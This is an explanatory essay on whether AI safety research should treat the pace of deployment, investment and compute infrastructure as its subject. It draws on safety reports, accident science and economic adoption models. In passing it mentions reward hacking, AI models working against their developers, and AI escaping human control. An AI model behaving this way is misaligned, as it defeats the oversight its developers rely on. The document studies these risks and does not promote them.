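# Should AI safety cover the pace of deployment, investment and infrastructure?

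## What does AI safety study now, and what does it take as given?

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. This includes harm that is already happening, such as fraud with cloned voices, and harm that is predicted, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control. Researchers mostly study how particular systems behave: whether a model does what its developers intended, what a criminal could do with it, and how an operator would notice that something had gone wrong.

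How much harm AI does also depends on how fast companies build stronger models and spread them through the economy, and on the money, chips, data centres and electricity they need to do it. Safety researchers often treat these as background conditions, which their research neither explains nor tries to change. They disagree about whether these conditions should fall within the field's scope, meaning the subjects it treats as its own to study or change. Under the definition that philosophers have named the Safety Conception, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI would count as AI safety, but in practice the field is narrower.

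### The main kinds of safety work

An AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of data. The strongest current models are general-purpose, so a single model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser.

Writers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky raised early worries that a machine with general intelligence might threaten human survival. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those worries into a technical agenda with five problems: a system may cause damage as a side effect of its task, score well on the measure its trainers chose without doing the job ("reward hacking"), produce work that is too long or too difficult for people to check, try dangerous things while learning, or fail in situations unlike its training. All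 five concern a system and its task. As stated, none depends on how many such systems exist or how soon the next one is due.

Several lines of work grew out of that agenda. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines alignment as making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability means understanding what happens inside a model. Evaluation tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave, for instance whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Monitoring means watching a system in use so that somebody can intervene. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) classes both monitoring and the means of intervening as "control". Governance research studies the rules, institutions and agreements under which companies and states build and use AI, so it concerns people and organisations more than models.

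An old count shows how much of each kind of research the leading companies published. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one dealt with better ways of training models on human feedback, 19 with converting a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand, ten with robustness and nine with safety evaluations. They found no papers on controlling models that might be working against their developers, a topic that Tegmark and colleagues listed among the field's research priorities a year later.

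This count can't show that company researchers ignore the pace of AI. Delaney and colleagues mapped technical research into building safe systems. They excluded technical work in support of governance and work on the contexts in which AI systems operate, which is where papers about pace or chips would fall. They also could see only what the companies chose to publish.

### Four factors that come apart

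The frontier is the field's term for the most capable models at a given time. Development pace is how fast the frontier's capabilities improve, whether or not anyone releases the models. Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, by the public or inside the company that built it. The deployment rate is how fast AI systems grow in number of uses, range of settings, and authority. A system that drafts a payment for a clerk to approve has less authority than one that sends the payment, even if both run on the same model.

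Investment is the money that goes into building and running AI. Much of it buys infrastructure, which includes chips, data centres, power supply and cloud services. Together these provide compute, the processing capacity developers need to train and run models.

Development, deployment, investment and infrastructure are connected, but they move separately. On development, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, while better methods make each unit of compute two to six times more effective annually. The speed of deployment has varied widely by use. Coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory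 approval, integration into clinics and the training of physicians.

Suppose a company finishes training a new model in January. From February its own engineers use the model to write code for a successor. In June the company gives access to a few dozen vetted security firms, and in December it opens the model to everyone. Whether that year was fast or slow depends on what is measured. Frontier capability jumped in January and the company used the model heavily from February, but public deployment hardly changed until December. The data centre was built before any of this, with money that investors had committed earlier still.

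Although the example is invented, Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies do have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. Internal use also affects the pace of development, because AI models can do AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains that better models speed up the research that produces the next one. The same paper distinguishes three uses of compute: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. A company that delays a public launch therefore keeps some compute free, and may well use it to develop the next model. Slow release does not imply slow development, and could even go with faster development.

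Conversely, if every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, businesses could still spend years finding new uses for existing ones.

### Taking as given, analysing, changing

A field can treat a factor such as the growth of compute in three ways. It can take the factor as given, as a researcher does when she designs a method for supervising models far larger than today's. This is reasonable, because she has to assume something about what is coming and has no say in it. The field can also analyse the factor, as an economist does when modelling why rival developers skimp on testing. Or it can try to change the factor, as someone does when drafting a legal cap on the size of training runs.

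Researchers can recognize a trend and still take it as given. Tegmark and colleagues call for more investment in safety research so that it can keep up with "commercially driven growth in system capabilities", but in making this call they do not consider whether the growth itself could be slower.

Much of the disagreement over the field's scope comes from treating analysis and intervention as a single proposal. If somebody says that safety researchers should care about how quickly companies build data centres, one listener hears a suggestion to count them and work out how they affect risk, while another hears a campaign to stop them. The usual reply, that safety researchers have no mandate to slow down an industry, is a fair objection to a campaign but not to the analysis. People who favour a wider scope confuse the two just as often. Evidence that a faster pace raises risk would not show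 that anyone can slow it without unacceptable downsides, let alone that safety researchers are the right people to try.

The separation isn't complete. A chip that reports what it is running is a measuring instrument, but it would also make a cap on training enforceable. Some technical work also relies on a power to intervene that it doesn't itself study, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) builds an argument on this. The safety range is the range of capability that current safety methods can handle. Progress in safety research extends it, while AI research in general pushes the frontier of capability outwards. Evaluators try to find out whether the frontier has left the safety range or is about to. If they find that it has, their result protects people only if somebody can then hold back training or release. The paper calls this ability capability restraint, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's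 term for being able to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it.

The argument shows that AI safety evaluation depends on restraint, but not that evaluators must be responsible for it, which may be less than its supporters want. People who make smoke detectors similarly rely on a fire brigade without having to run one. They would still want to know whether the town has a brigade, and an evaluator who takes restraint for granted hasn't checked whether it exists.

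### Where the field's own documents draw the line

Scope statements are the most direct evidence of what researchers think their field is for. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, by Tegmark and colleagues, came out of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of the main AI companies and of government safety institutes. It covers only technical safety research, "excluding AI policy research", and sorts that research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It also states that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety, so the limit on its scope is a division of labour and doesn't imply that policy is unimportant.

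Even within that limit, Tegmark and colleagues classify some infrastructure research as control research. It includes work on tracking where AI hardware goes, legally and illegally, and on mechanisms built into chips that could block a job that fails an authentication check. They suggest that such mechanisms might one day help verify international agreements. They treat how to track and govern chips as a technical question, but do not discuss how many chips there should be.

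The 2026 edition followed a second meeting that May. It adds societal resilience, previously a short subsection, as a fourth area, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunction had shown prevention to be insufficient. Policy research stays out of scope, and the contributors describe the result as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. But they now want pace to be measured. They call for metrics of how far AI is automating AI research, and for researchers to assess how plausible and how close an unmanageable acceleration might be. In their conclusion they go beyond their own scope and warn that racing to build powerful AI may be against everyone's interests if it means cutting corners.

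In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues set a different scope, covering only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of capability. They make no specific policy recommendations. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Governments initiated the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

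Within those bounds they analyse all four factors at some length:

- On investment, they note that Meta and OpenAI had announced plans to spend $65 billion and $500 billion on compute infrastructure. If such bets fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut back sharply, and the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow.
- On infrastructure, they expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts of power. They judge that energy will probably not stop the growth of compute before then.
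- On development pace, they describe how competition punishes a company that delays a model for extra testing, and how legislation takes years while capabilities improve month by month.
- On deployment, they discuss the lags in medicine and elsewhere, and they list staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, among the ways to reduce risk.

This is a lot of attention for factors that the field supposedly ignores. The assessment excludes environmental impacts, so it treats power plants and data centres mainly as limits on how capable AI can become, and much less as sources of harm. It also gives no advice, which reflects the kind of document it is more than its authors' beliefs. Its advisory panel includes nominees from China, India and the European Union, and a scientific assessment could hardly prescribe how fast AI should advance and keep the support of them all.

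### Work that already takes pace as its subject

Governance researchers have studied pace for a decade. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) surveys the earlier work it builds on. Formal models of AI races go back at least to a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. Researchers use them to study why competing developers may neglect safety and how policy could change their choices. Other researchers study the timing of deployment, weighing the safety gained by waiting against the hazards of waiting. Economists have asked how a society should divide its researchers between work that raises consumption and work that saves lives or adds to a stock of safety technology. There is also a separate literature on compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that some current governance approaches use the amount of training compute to decide which risk-management duties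 apply.

Some people have gone beyond analysis. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter also asked for oversight of large pools of computing capacity. It cited OpenAI's statement that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and added, "That point is now." The letter lists 31,810 signatures, but no such pause followed.

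The letter is a good test of the definitions above because it aimed to slow development but not deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, said the pause would not cover systems already on the market. It suggested that a threshold of computation per training run could define which projects had to stop, since most researchers regarded that quantity as a good proxy for a model's power. The proposal would therefore have used infrastructure to control the pace of development, while the spread of existing chatbots continued.

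Future of Life Institute staff drafted the letter in consultation with AI experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which recommends no policies. Both men sat on the planning committee of the 2025 Singapore Consensus, which excludes policy research. The same people take all three stances in different documents for different readers, so it is misleading to speak of a narrow camp that has never thought about pace and a broad camp that has.

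The institute went further in its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has over 134,000 signatures. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. By 2026, researchers were also examining proposals for pacing, which would limit the speed of development without stopping it.

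The claim that AI safety ignores the pace of AI is therefore false for the field as a whole. It fits technical safety research, though a weaker version is more accurate. People who work on alignment, interpretability and evaluation mostly take development pace, deployment, investment and infrastructure as given. They have recently begun to measure some of these, but they seldom treat changing them as part of their job. It is harder to say how much of the field this describes, because scope statements show what a group of researchers agreed to write about together, and the one count of papers excluded governance from the start.

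## What should decide whether a subject belongs to AI safety?

A scope statement shows what a group of researchers counts as AI safety, but judging whether that scope is sensible requires a criterion, a general test of which projects belong to the field. Some writers base the test on a project's aim, some on what makes AI dangerous, and others on the methods researchers share. These criteria lead to different conclusions about whether AI safety should cover the pace of deployment, investment and infrastructure.

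Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. A researcher who studies lending to data centres may struggle to get a safety grant if funders regard her subject as economics.

### Defining the field by its aim

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini gave the name "Safety Conception" to the view that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI's development and deployment.

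Their method is "conceptual engineering", which means asking what a term should mean, given what people need it for. They suspect that many safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but apply a narrower idea in practice. They think a good concept of AI safety should explain what the field's standard research programmes have in common, and that using it should help reduce harm from AI.

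Harding and Kirk-Giannini use these requirements to argue against two narrower ideas of AI safety. The first is that AI safety is about catastrophes caused by future systems. They reply that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, a model that produces hate speech and a model that produces bomb-making instructions both learned to do so from their training data. The second idea is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, with its established methods for identifying hazards and estimating risks. They object that this would exclude philosophical work on whether AI agents would seek power, as well as proposals to license models according to the compute used to train them. They therefore already count at least one way of governing infrastructure as AI safety.

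The focus on catastrophe may be stronger in how researchers describe the field than in its journals. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed safety papers published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with human extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini take much of their evidence from preprints and online forums, which a review of peer-reviewed papers would miss.

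How does the Safety Conception handle the subjects at issue here? Take three invented projects:

- An economist measures how quickly hospitals adopt diagnostic AI, to learn whether the tools arrive faster than staff can be trained to catch their mistakes.
- A finance researcher examines whether AI companies that borrowed heavily to build data centres cut testing short to bring in revenue sooner.
- A trade specialist traces where advanced chips end up, so that governments could verify a limit on training.

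Work on the pace of deployment, investment and infrastructure belongs to AI safety because it aims to reduce harm. The same work would not belong if it were done to forecast software sales, price bonds or advise a chipmaker's shareholders.

If purpose decides what counts as AI safety, two people could run identical analyses on identical data and only one would be doing AI safety, which is slightly odd. A bond analyst might well find out more about pressure on safety testing than a safety researcher does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the focus on catastrophe for a similar reason. Two papers could contain much the same experiments and only the one framed around future systems would qualify, which they call gatekeeping. Their own test would include more work, but it also depends on why somebody did it.

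Under this test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on justice for people AI has already harmed, unless the research also aims to reduce harm. For example, if residents object to a data centre because nobody asked them, their complaint is about legitimacy and falls outside AI safety, whereas research on reducing the centre's pollution falls inside, if that is what they object to.

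The Safety Conception includes no ranking of the projects it covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would make the field better at reducing harm, but they imagine a community that also chooses projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. Such a community can hardly do worse with a wide field than with a narrow one, because it has more options and picks the best of them. The good choices come from how the community sets priorities, though, and a real community could adopt the wide definition and still fund whatever was fashionable. Their argument is a good reason not to rule out data-centre finance in advance, but it doesn't show that the field should spend money on it.

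### Defining the problem so that pace is part of it

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, starts from the problem of how to avoid losing control of highly capable AI, rather than from a field. People can't choose how hard this problem is technically, but they can improve their ability to deal with it. He divides that ability into three "security factors": safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves.

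In his model, each developer has its own safety range and its own frontier, which is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far. A developer needs all three abilities to keep its frontier inside its safety range.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where parts of the walls and floor are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for spotting it. They also need to be able to stand still until the lamp has finished. Even with an excellent lamp, they will be poisoned if they walk faster than it melts the slime.

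On this view, pace is part of the problem's definition, because the danger depends on how fast the frontier moves compared with the edge of the safety range. Investment and infrastructure are also part of it, since Carlsmith's examples of restraint include limits on a developer's compute, money and talent, and investors withdrawing their funds.

How much pace matters still depends on where the edge is. Carlsmith notes that somebody who thinks AI development is safe by default might not draw an edge at all, in which case restraint would have no purpose. What a given delay would achieve is a separate question. He also calls this a "toy model" and says it leaves out, among other things, the distinction between development and deployment. It treats an AI system tested by ten engineers as equally far along as the same system used by a billion people, so it is much better suited to thinking about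 the pace of development than the rate of deployment.

Carlsmith adds a catch-all factor, "backdrop capacity", for how well a civilisation functions in general. It covers economic growth, health, education, courts and the quality of public debate, all of which affect the three security factors. If everything that affects those factors belonged to AI safety, primary education would too. Carlsmith doesn't claim this, since he is describing what a civilisation needs rather than what one group of researchers should work on. His model gives a good reason to think that pace matters to safety, but we need a further argument to decide who should study pace.

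### What other industries learned about pressure and speed

Researchers in older industries faced a similar choice about whether safety engineers could study only the machine or also had to study the company that runs it and the government that regulates it. Jens Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control systems for hazardous industrial plants. Because of what they found in accident records, they went on to study the operators, then the managers, and finally the law.

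*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push for lower costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do the job to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary. People often can't tell how close they are to it, because a well-designed plant has several layers of protection and nothing visibly goes wrong when somebody skips one.

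Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Shipbuilders had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Managers put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a port with a different kind of berth. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see the combined effect. Rasmussen concludes that in accidents of this kind, if the final trigger had been removed, something else would have caused the disaster.

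He was also interested in ownership. After another ferry accident, a marine safety official said on television that safety at sea might decline because banks and investors were increasingly running the ships. One official's remark is weak evidence, but it shows finance came up in accident research long before anyone asked whether it belonged in AI safety.

Building on Rasmussen's work, Nancy Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that safety is a property of a whole system, so nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing about the plant around it. She describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England whose programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor,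 when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. As programmed, the computer kept the flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although every component had worked as specified.

Leveson therefore treats accidents as failures of control. The people who should be in control include managers, regulators and legislators as well as operators. Each of them needs a goal, a way to influence the process, an accurate model of it and information about its current state. Rapid change undermines both the model and the information. Standards can take years to write, so regulators may be supervising a technology that has changed in the meantime. When high-pressure steam engines spread in the nineteenth century, boilers kept exploding until well after mid-century, when engineers worked out how steam behaves inside them.

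Several writers now apply this tradition to AI. In Leveson's terms, an AI model that has passed its safety tests is like the valve. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that tests for alignment or bias measure a component, and that safety also depends on the organisations that build and use it. They list permanent rush among the hazards. One of their examples is the submarine USS Scorpion, lost after the US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), AI companies' safety frameworks cover only the model and its immediate surroundings. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and the paper takes this to apply to the whole system, including the people in it.

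This analogy is at its strongest where it concerns organisations. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, looked at AI companies for four warning signs from past disasters:

- commercial pressure that makes safety work look like an obstacle
- a habit of treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety
- warnings that don't reach the people who make decisions
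- overseers who lose their independence

They find all four. The clearest parallel is with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months. Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI companies similarly write, apply and enforce the policies meant to limit their own releases, and this parallel holds regardless of how aircraft or AI models work.

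It is harder to show that AI companies are drifting towards an accident. Engineers could measure the erosion of the shuttle Challenger's rubber seals, but an AI model's faults are harder to measure and sometimes hard to tell from normal behaviour. Barkett and colleagues also concede that the full evidence of drift appears only after a disaster, and that the evidence so far would also fit companies that are learning as they go. To tell the difference, they suggest looking at what leads companies to revise their safety policies. Companies that are learning would respond to new safety findings, while those that are drifting would respond to what competitors do. Running that test requires treating competition as part of the subject.

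The hazard itself also differs. The ferry stayed much the same while people wore away its protections, but a frontier AI developer builds a more capable system each time, so it could keep every protection in place and still leave the safety range. Rasmussen's model can help explain why a company under pressure skips tests, but it can't be used to determine what level of capability is too high for the company's existing tests.

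Rasmussen himself warned against generalising across hazards. Safety managers can count small, frequent accidents, such as workplace injuries, and see what helps. After each larger, rarer accident, such as a plane crash, engineers improve the design. A nuclear meltdown is too serious to learn from this way, so designers have to predict how one could happen and build independent barriers whose reliability they can check. Voice-cloning fraud resembles workplace injuries. Losing control of an AI system would call for the nuclear approach, but AI developers don't have predictive models as good as those of nuclear designers.

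People who want to slow AI down should be careful about citing Rasmussen, whose work supports research into pace and commercial pressure as causes of accidents but gives much less support to delay as the cure. He expected people to adapt to extra safety margins and use them up, and he preferred to show workers where the boundary of safe operation was and teach them to cope near it. If a law required three months of testing before each release, companies might respond by doing less testing earlier in development.

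A safety-science approach widens the field in some directions but not all. Kroll and colleagues include company culture and incentives in AI safety, but they reject the study of risks from hypothetical future inventions. Those risks are Carlsmith's main concern, so each side could reasonably call the other's approach narrow.

### Defining the field by its methods

A rival criterion defines a field as people who share methods and can check one another's work. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) give part of the case for it in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as an AI system's property of avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks.

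Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that arrives altered. If random noise altered it, a checksum will usually reveal the error. A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates. An attacker who alters the message can calculate a new checksum to match, so protection against attackers requires cryptography and a secret key. The two problems look alike to the person reading the message, but they need different tools and experts. Lin and colleagues worry that blurring such distinctions dilutes research.

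They draw the line by whether anyone intends harm, but their point about tools applies more widely. An interpretability researcher has no special ability to judge a loan agreement, and reviewers at a machine-learning conference would probably miss the mistakes in a paper about one. Food prices affect heart disease, but that doesn't make agricultural economics part of cardiology. By this test, the hospital study belongs to health economics, the study of data-centre debt to finance, and most of the chip study to trade research.

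One can hold this view and still take pace seriously. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) argues that many harms arise in the institutions that use AI, for instance when incentives to deploy quickly leave staff poorly trained. Terren assigns these problems to AI governance and reserves the term "model-level safety" for whether the tool works as intended. The disagreement is therefore about who studies these problems, since they get studied either way.

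A test based on methods, though, would break up the current field of AI safety if applied strictly. The field includes both philosophical arguments about power-seeking and statistical techniques for spotting unusual inputs, which use largely different methods. Its members are connected more by history than by method. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* attributes much of the field's direction to effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing threats to human survival as a long-term moral priority.

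Rasmussen's experience suggests a more serious objection to the methods test. In hazardous industries, engineers studied the equipment, psychologists the operators, management scholars the company, and lawyers the regulations. When his group combined the results, they still couldn't explain how the whole system managed risk. People adapted to each local improvement in ways that nobody studying one level had predicted. If debt leads an AI company to shorten its testing, a finance researcher may not know which tests matter, and an evaluator may never look at the company's accounts. The methods test is a good guide to who is competent to do a piece of work, but a poor guide to problems that require two kinds of expertise, as the effects of pace and investment on safety often do.

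### Relevance, membership and priority

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up three questions. The question of relevance is whether changing a factor would change how much harm AI does. The question of membership is whether AI safety researchers should treat the factor as part of their field. The question of priority is whether the next grant or year of work would prevent more harm if spent on that factor than on something else.

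Carlsmith, Rasmussen and Leveson mostly give reasons why a subject is relevant to AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, like people who define a field by its methods, argue about what belongs to the field. None of them has shown that pace, investment or infrastructure deserves priority over, say, interpretability.

A subject can be relevant to AI safety without belonging to the field, or belong to the field without being a priority. Chip supply is relevant if it affects who can train dangerous models. That alone doesn't make all of it part of AI safety, because trade economists may already produce the figures that safety researchers need. But a technical question within it, such as whether a chip can reliably report what it is being used for, could be both a safety question and an urgent one. How quickly hospitals adopt AI could be highly relevant and clearly within the field, but studying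 it might still be a poor use of the next grant if nobody can influence the pace or plenty of people are already studying it.

People often confuse these questions when they argue about scope. Someone who says "Investment makes AI riskier, so safety researchers should study finance" assumes that any subject relevant to AI safety belongs to the field. Someone who says "Safety researchers can't influence investment, so it isn't a safety issue" gives a reason to make investment a low priority, but concludes that it is irrelevant.

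The Safety Conception is the better rule for deciding what belongs to AI safety, because it doesn't exclude a subject before anyone has checked whether it matters. The methods test is more useful for deciding who should do the work. A finance researcher studying whether debt shortens safety testing could then count as an AI safety researcher, and interpretability researchers wouldn't have to learn finance.

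## Does faster deployment cause more harm?

Fast deployment exposes more people to an AI system's faults before anyone has found them, and it gives hospitals, schools and regulators less time to prepare. But people discover some faults only by using a system, and a slower rollout mostly delays the discovery of those faults. Whether speed adds harm therefore depends on how people discover a fault and whether they can still withdraw the system afterwards.

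Researchers who study floods and earthquakes divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is whatever can cause harm, exposure is how many people or things it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly it hurts or damages them if it does. A strong earthquake in an empty desert is a severe hazard with almost no exposure. The same earthquake in a city has high exposure, and it kills far more people if the buildings are weak.

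If a medical chatbot occasionally recommends a dangerous dose, that tendency is the hazard. Exposure is the number of patients whose doses it suggests, and their vulnerability depends on whether a pharmacist checks those doses. The deployment rate directly affects exposure. It also affects vulnerability, because a hospital that introduces the chatbot over three years has more time to teach its pharmacists which mistakes to look for than one that introduces it in three weeks.

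Extra time doesn't always make people safer. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much they have reason to. A pharmacist who has watched the chatbot get a thousand doses right may stop checking them. The three years help only if the hospital uses them to prepare.

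Speed is also different from scale. If the chatbot harms one patient in 100,000 and nobody learns about the fault, it will harm about ten in a million patients whether the hospital system treats them in a week or a decade. Going slower postpones both the harm and the benefits. It reduces the harm only if somebody uses the extra time to find the fault, fix it or prepare for it.

### How long it takes to notice

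In an invented example, a fault harms someone in 1 of every 100,000 uses of a product. One company rolls the product out quickly, to a million uses a day, and another rolls it out slowly, to 10,000.

| | 1 million uses a day | 10,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per day | 10 | 0.1 |
| Harms before discovery, if noticing takes 30 days | 300 | 3 |
| Harms before discovery, if noticing takes 30 reported cases | 30 (after 3 days) | 30 (after 300 days) |

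Suppose a product has a harmful fault, and one rollout reaches people a hundred times as fast as another. If the fault takes 30 days to notice however many people use the product, the fast rollout causes a hundred times as much harm. If investigators need 30 reported cases to see the pattern, both rollouts cause the same harm, but the fault is found within a few days in the fast rollout and after most of a year in the slow one. The pace of deployment therefore affects total harm much more when finding a fault takes a fixed time than when it takes a certain number of reported cases.

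Speed still matters somewhat in the second case, because a company needs time to fix a fault after noticing it. Suppose each company takes another ten days to correct the product and keeps selling it meanwhile. In that time, the fast rollout causes 100 more harms and the slow one causes 1 more, bringing the totals to 130 and 31. A company that can switch the product off within an hour has a much better argument for moving fast than one that can't.

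If a dose makes patients ill within hours, cases will appear quickly, but a decline in pupils' ability to write an essay might take years to show up in exam results, even if every pupil in the country used the same chatbot. Kasneci and Kasneci think many of the most consequential failures are of this slower type, in that they look like ordinary work, build up over many sessions, and weaken the checks that would have caught them. If they are right, deployment speed matters more than a list of dramatic incidents would suggest. However, their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such failures are.

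### What the economic models assume

Economists have modelled how fast a society should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about learning.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning about a new technology's risks takes time. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, its date doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched. Each year without a disaster therefore makes it less likely that one is coming, and society can learn this without switching more sectors.

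In the paper's numerical example, the chance that the new technology will cause a disaster starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and when it does, half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. By the paper's equation for updating beliefs, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, move slowly at first, and speed up as confidence in the technology grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year.

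In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption of a new technology takes almost 60 years if the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year. Faster improvement slows adoption for two reasons. The model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement makes it worse to be stuck with the technology. Faster improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay loses relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with the output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

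Private firms in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax can delay adoption in every sector, but it can't change the order of adoption. That is a problem if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. In such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from high-damage sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting other sectors decide for themselves.

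The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on assumed damages of one to five times a sector's output and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman say the true values are hugely uncertain. They also say faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in a journal in 2025) assumes the opposite about learning. In its two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so nobody can find out in that period without some adoption.

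A made-up example illustrates this effect. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and there is a 40 percent chance that it is. Results in the second period count for 0.9 as much as results in the first. Adopting everywhere in the first period has an expected value of 1 minus 1.2, a loss of 0.2, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, society drops it. If it isn't (a 60 percent chance), society gets another period of benefits, worth 0.54 in expectation. The total expected value is therefore 0.34, so a planner should adopt at once despite expecting a loss in the first period.

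That works only if society can stop using AI after adopting it. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, learning makes optimists more careful and some pessimists bolder. With the numbers above, a planner who put the chance of harm at 30 percent would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but if she can learn, she should start with only about 60 percent of the economy. At 35 percent, she would adopt it nowhere without learning, but with learning she should start with a bit under half of the economy.

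Gans calls learning about a technology without adopting it "lab learning". He thinks it works well for drugs and buildings but less well where people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A laboratory test might show that a chatbot makes it harder to assess students' work, but not how schools and students would adapt over five years. This is a good point, but it is a weak argument for faster deployment when the effects take five years to appear. Gans's model has no such delay, because full adoption reveals everything by the end of the first period. The model also always has a second period, so it can't represent a harm that leaves nobody able to change course.

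*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both ways, and for side effects that appear only once a technology is widely used and enough time has passed. In its model, scaling up is irreversible. The firm choosing the pace knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it gains disproportionately if things go well or bears only part of the harm if they don't.

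Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the technology may have spread by each date, and adjusts the cap as new information arrives. The firm can't exceed the cap, but it may always go slower without paying anything. If it does, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and going slower keeps open the option of stopping. They prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however much risk it wants to take. Among the policies that match this guarantee, only theirs would never give a regulator reason to replace it later. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) had favoured a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments.

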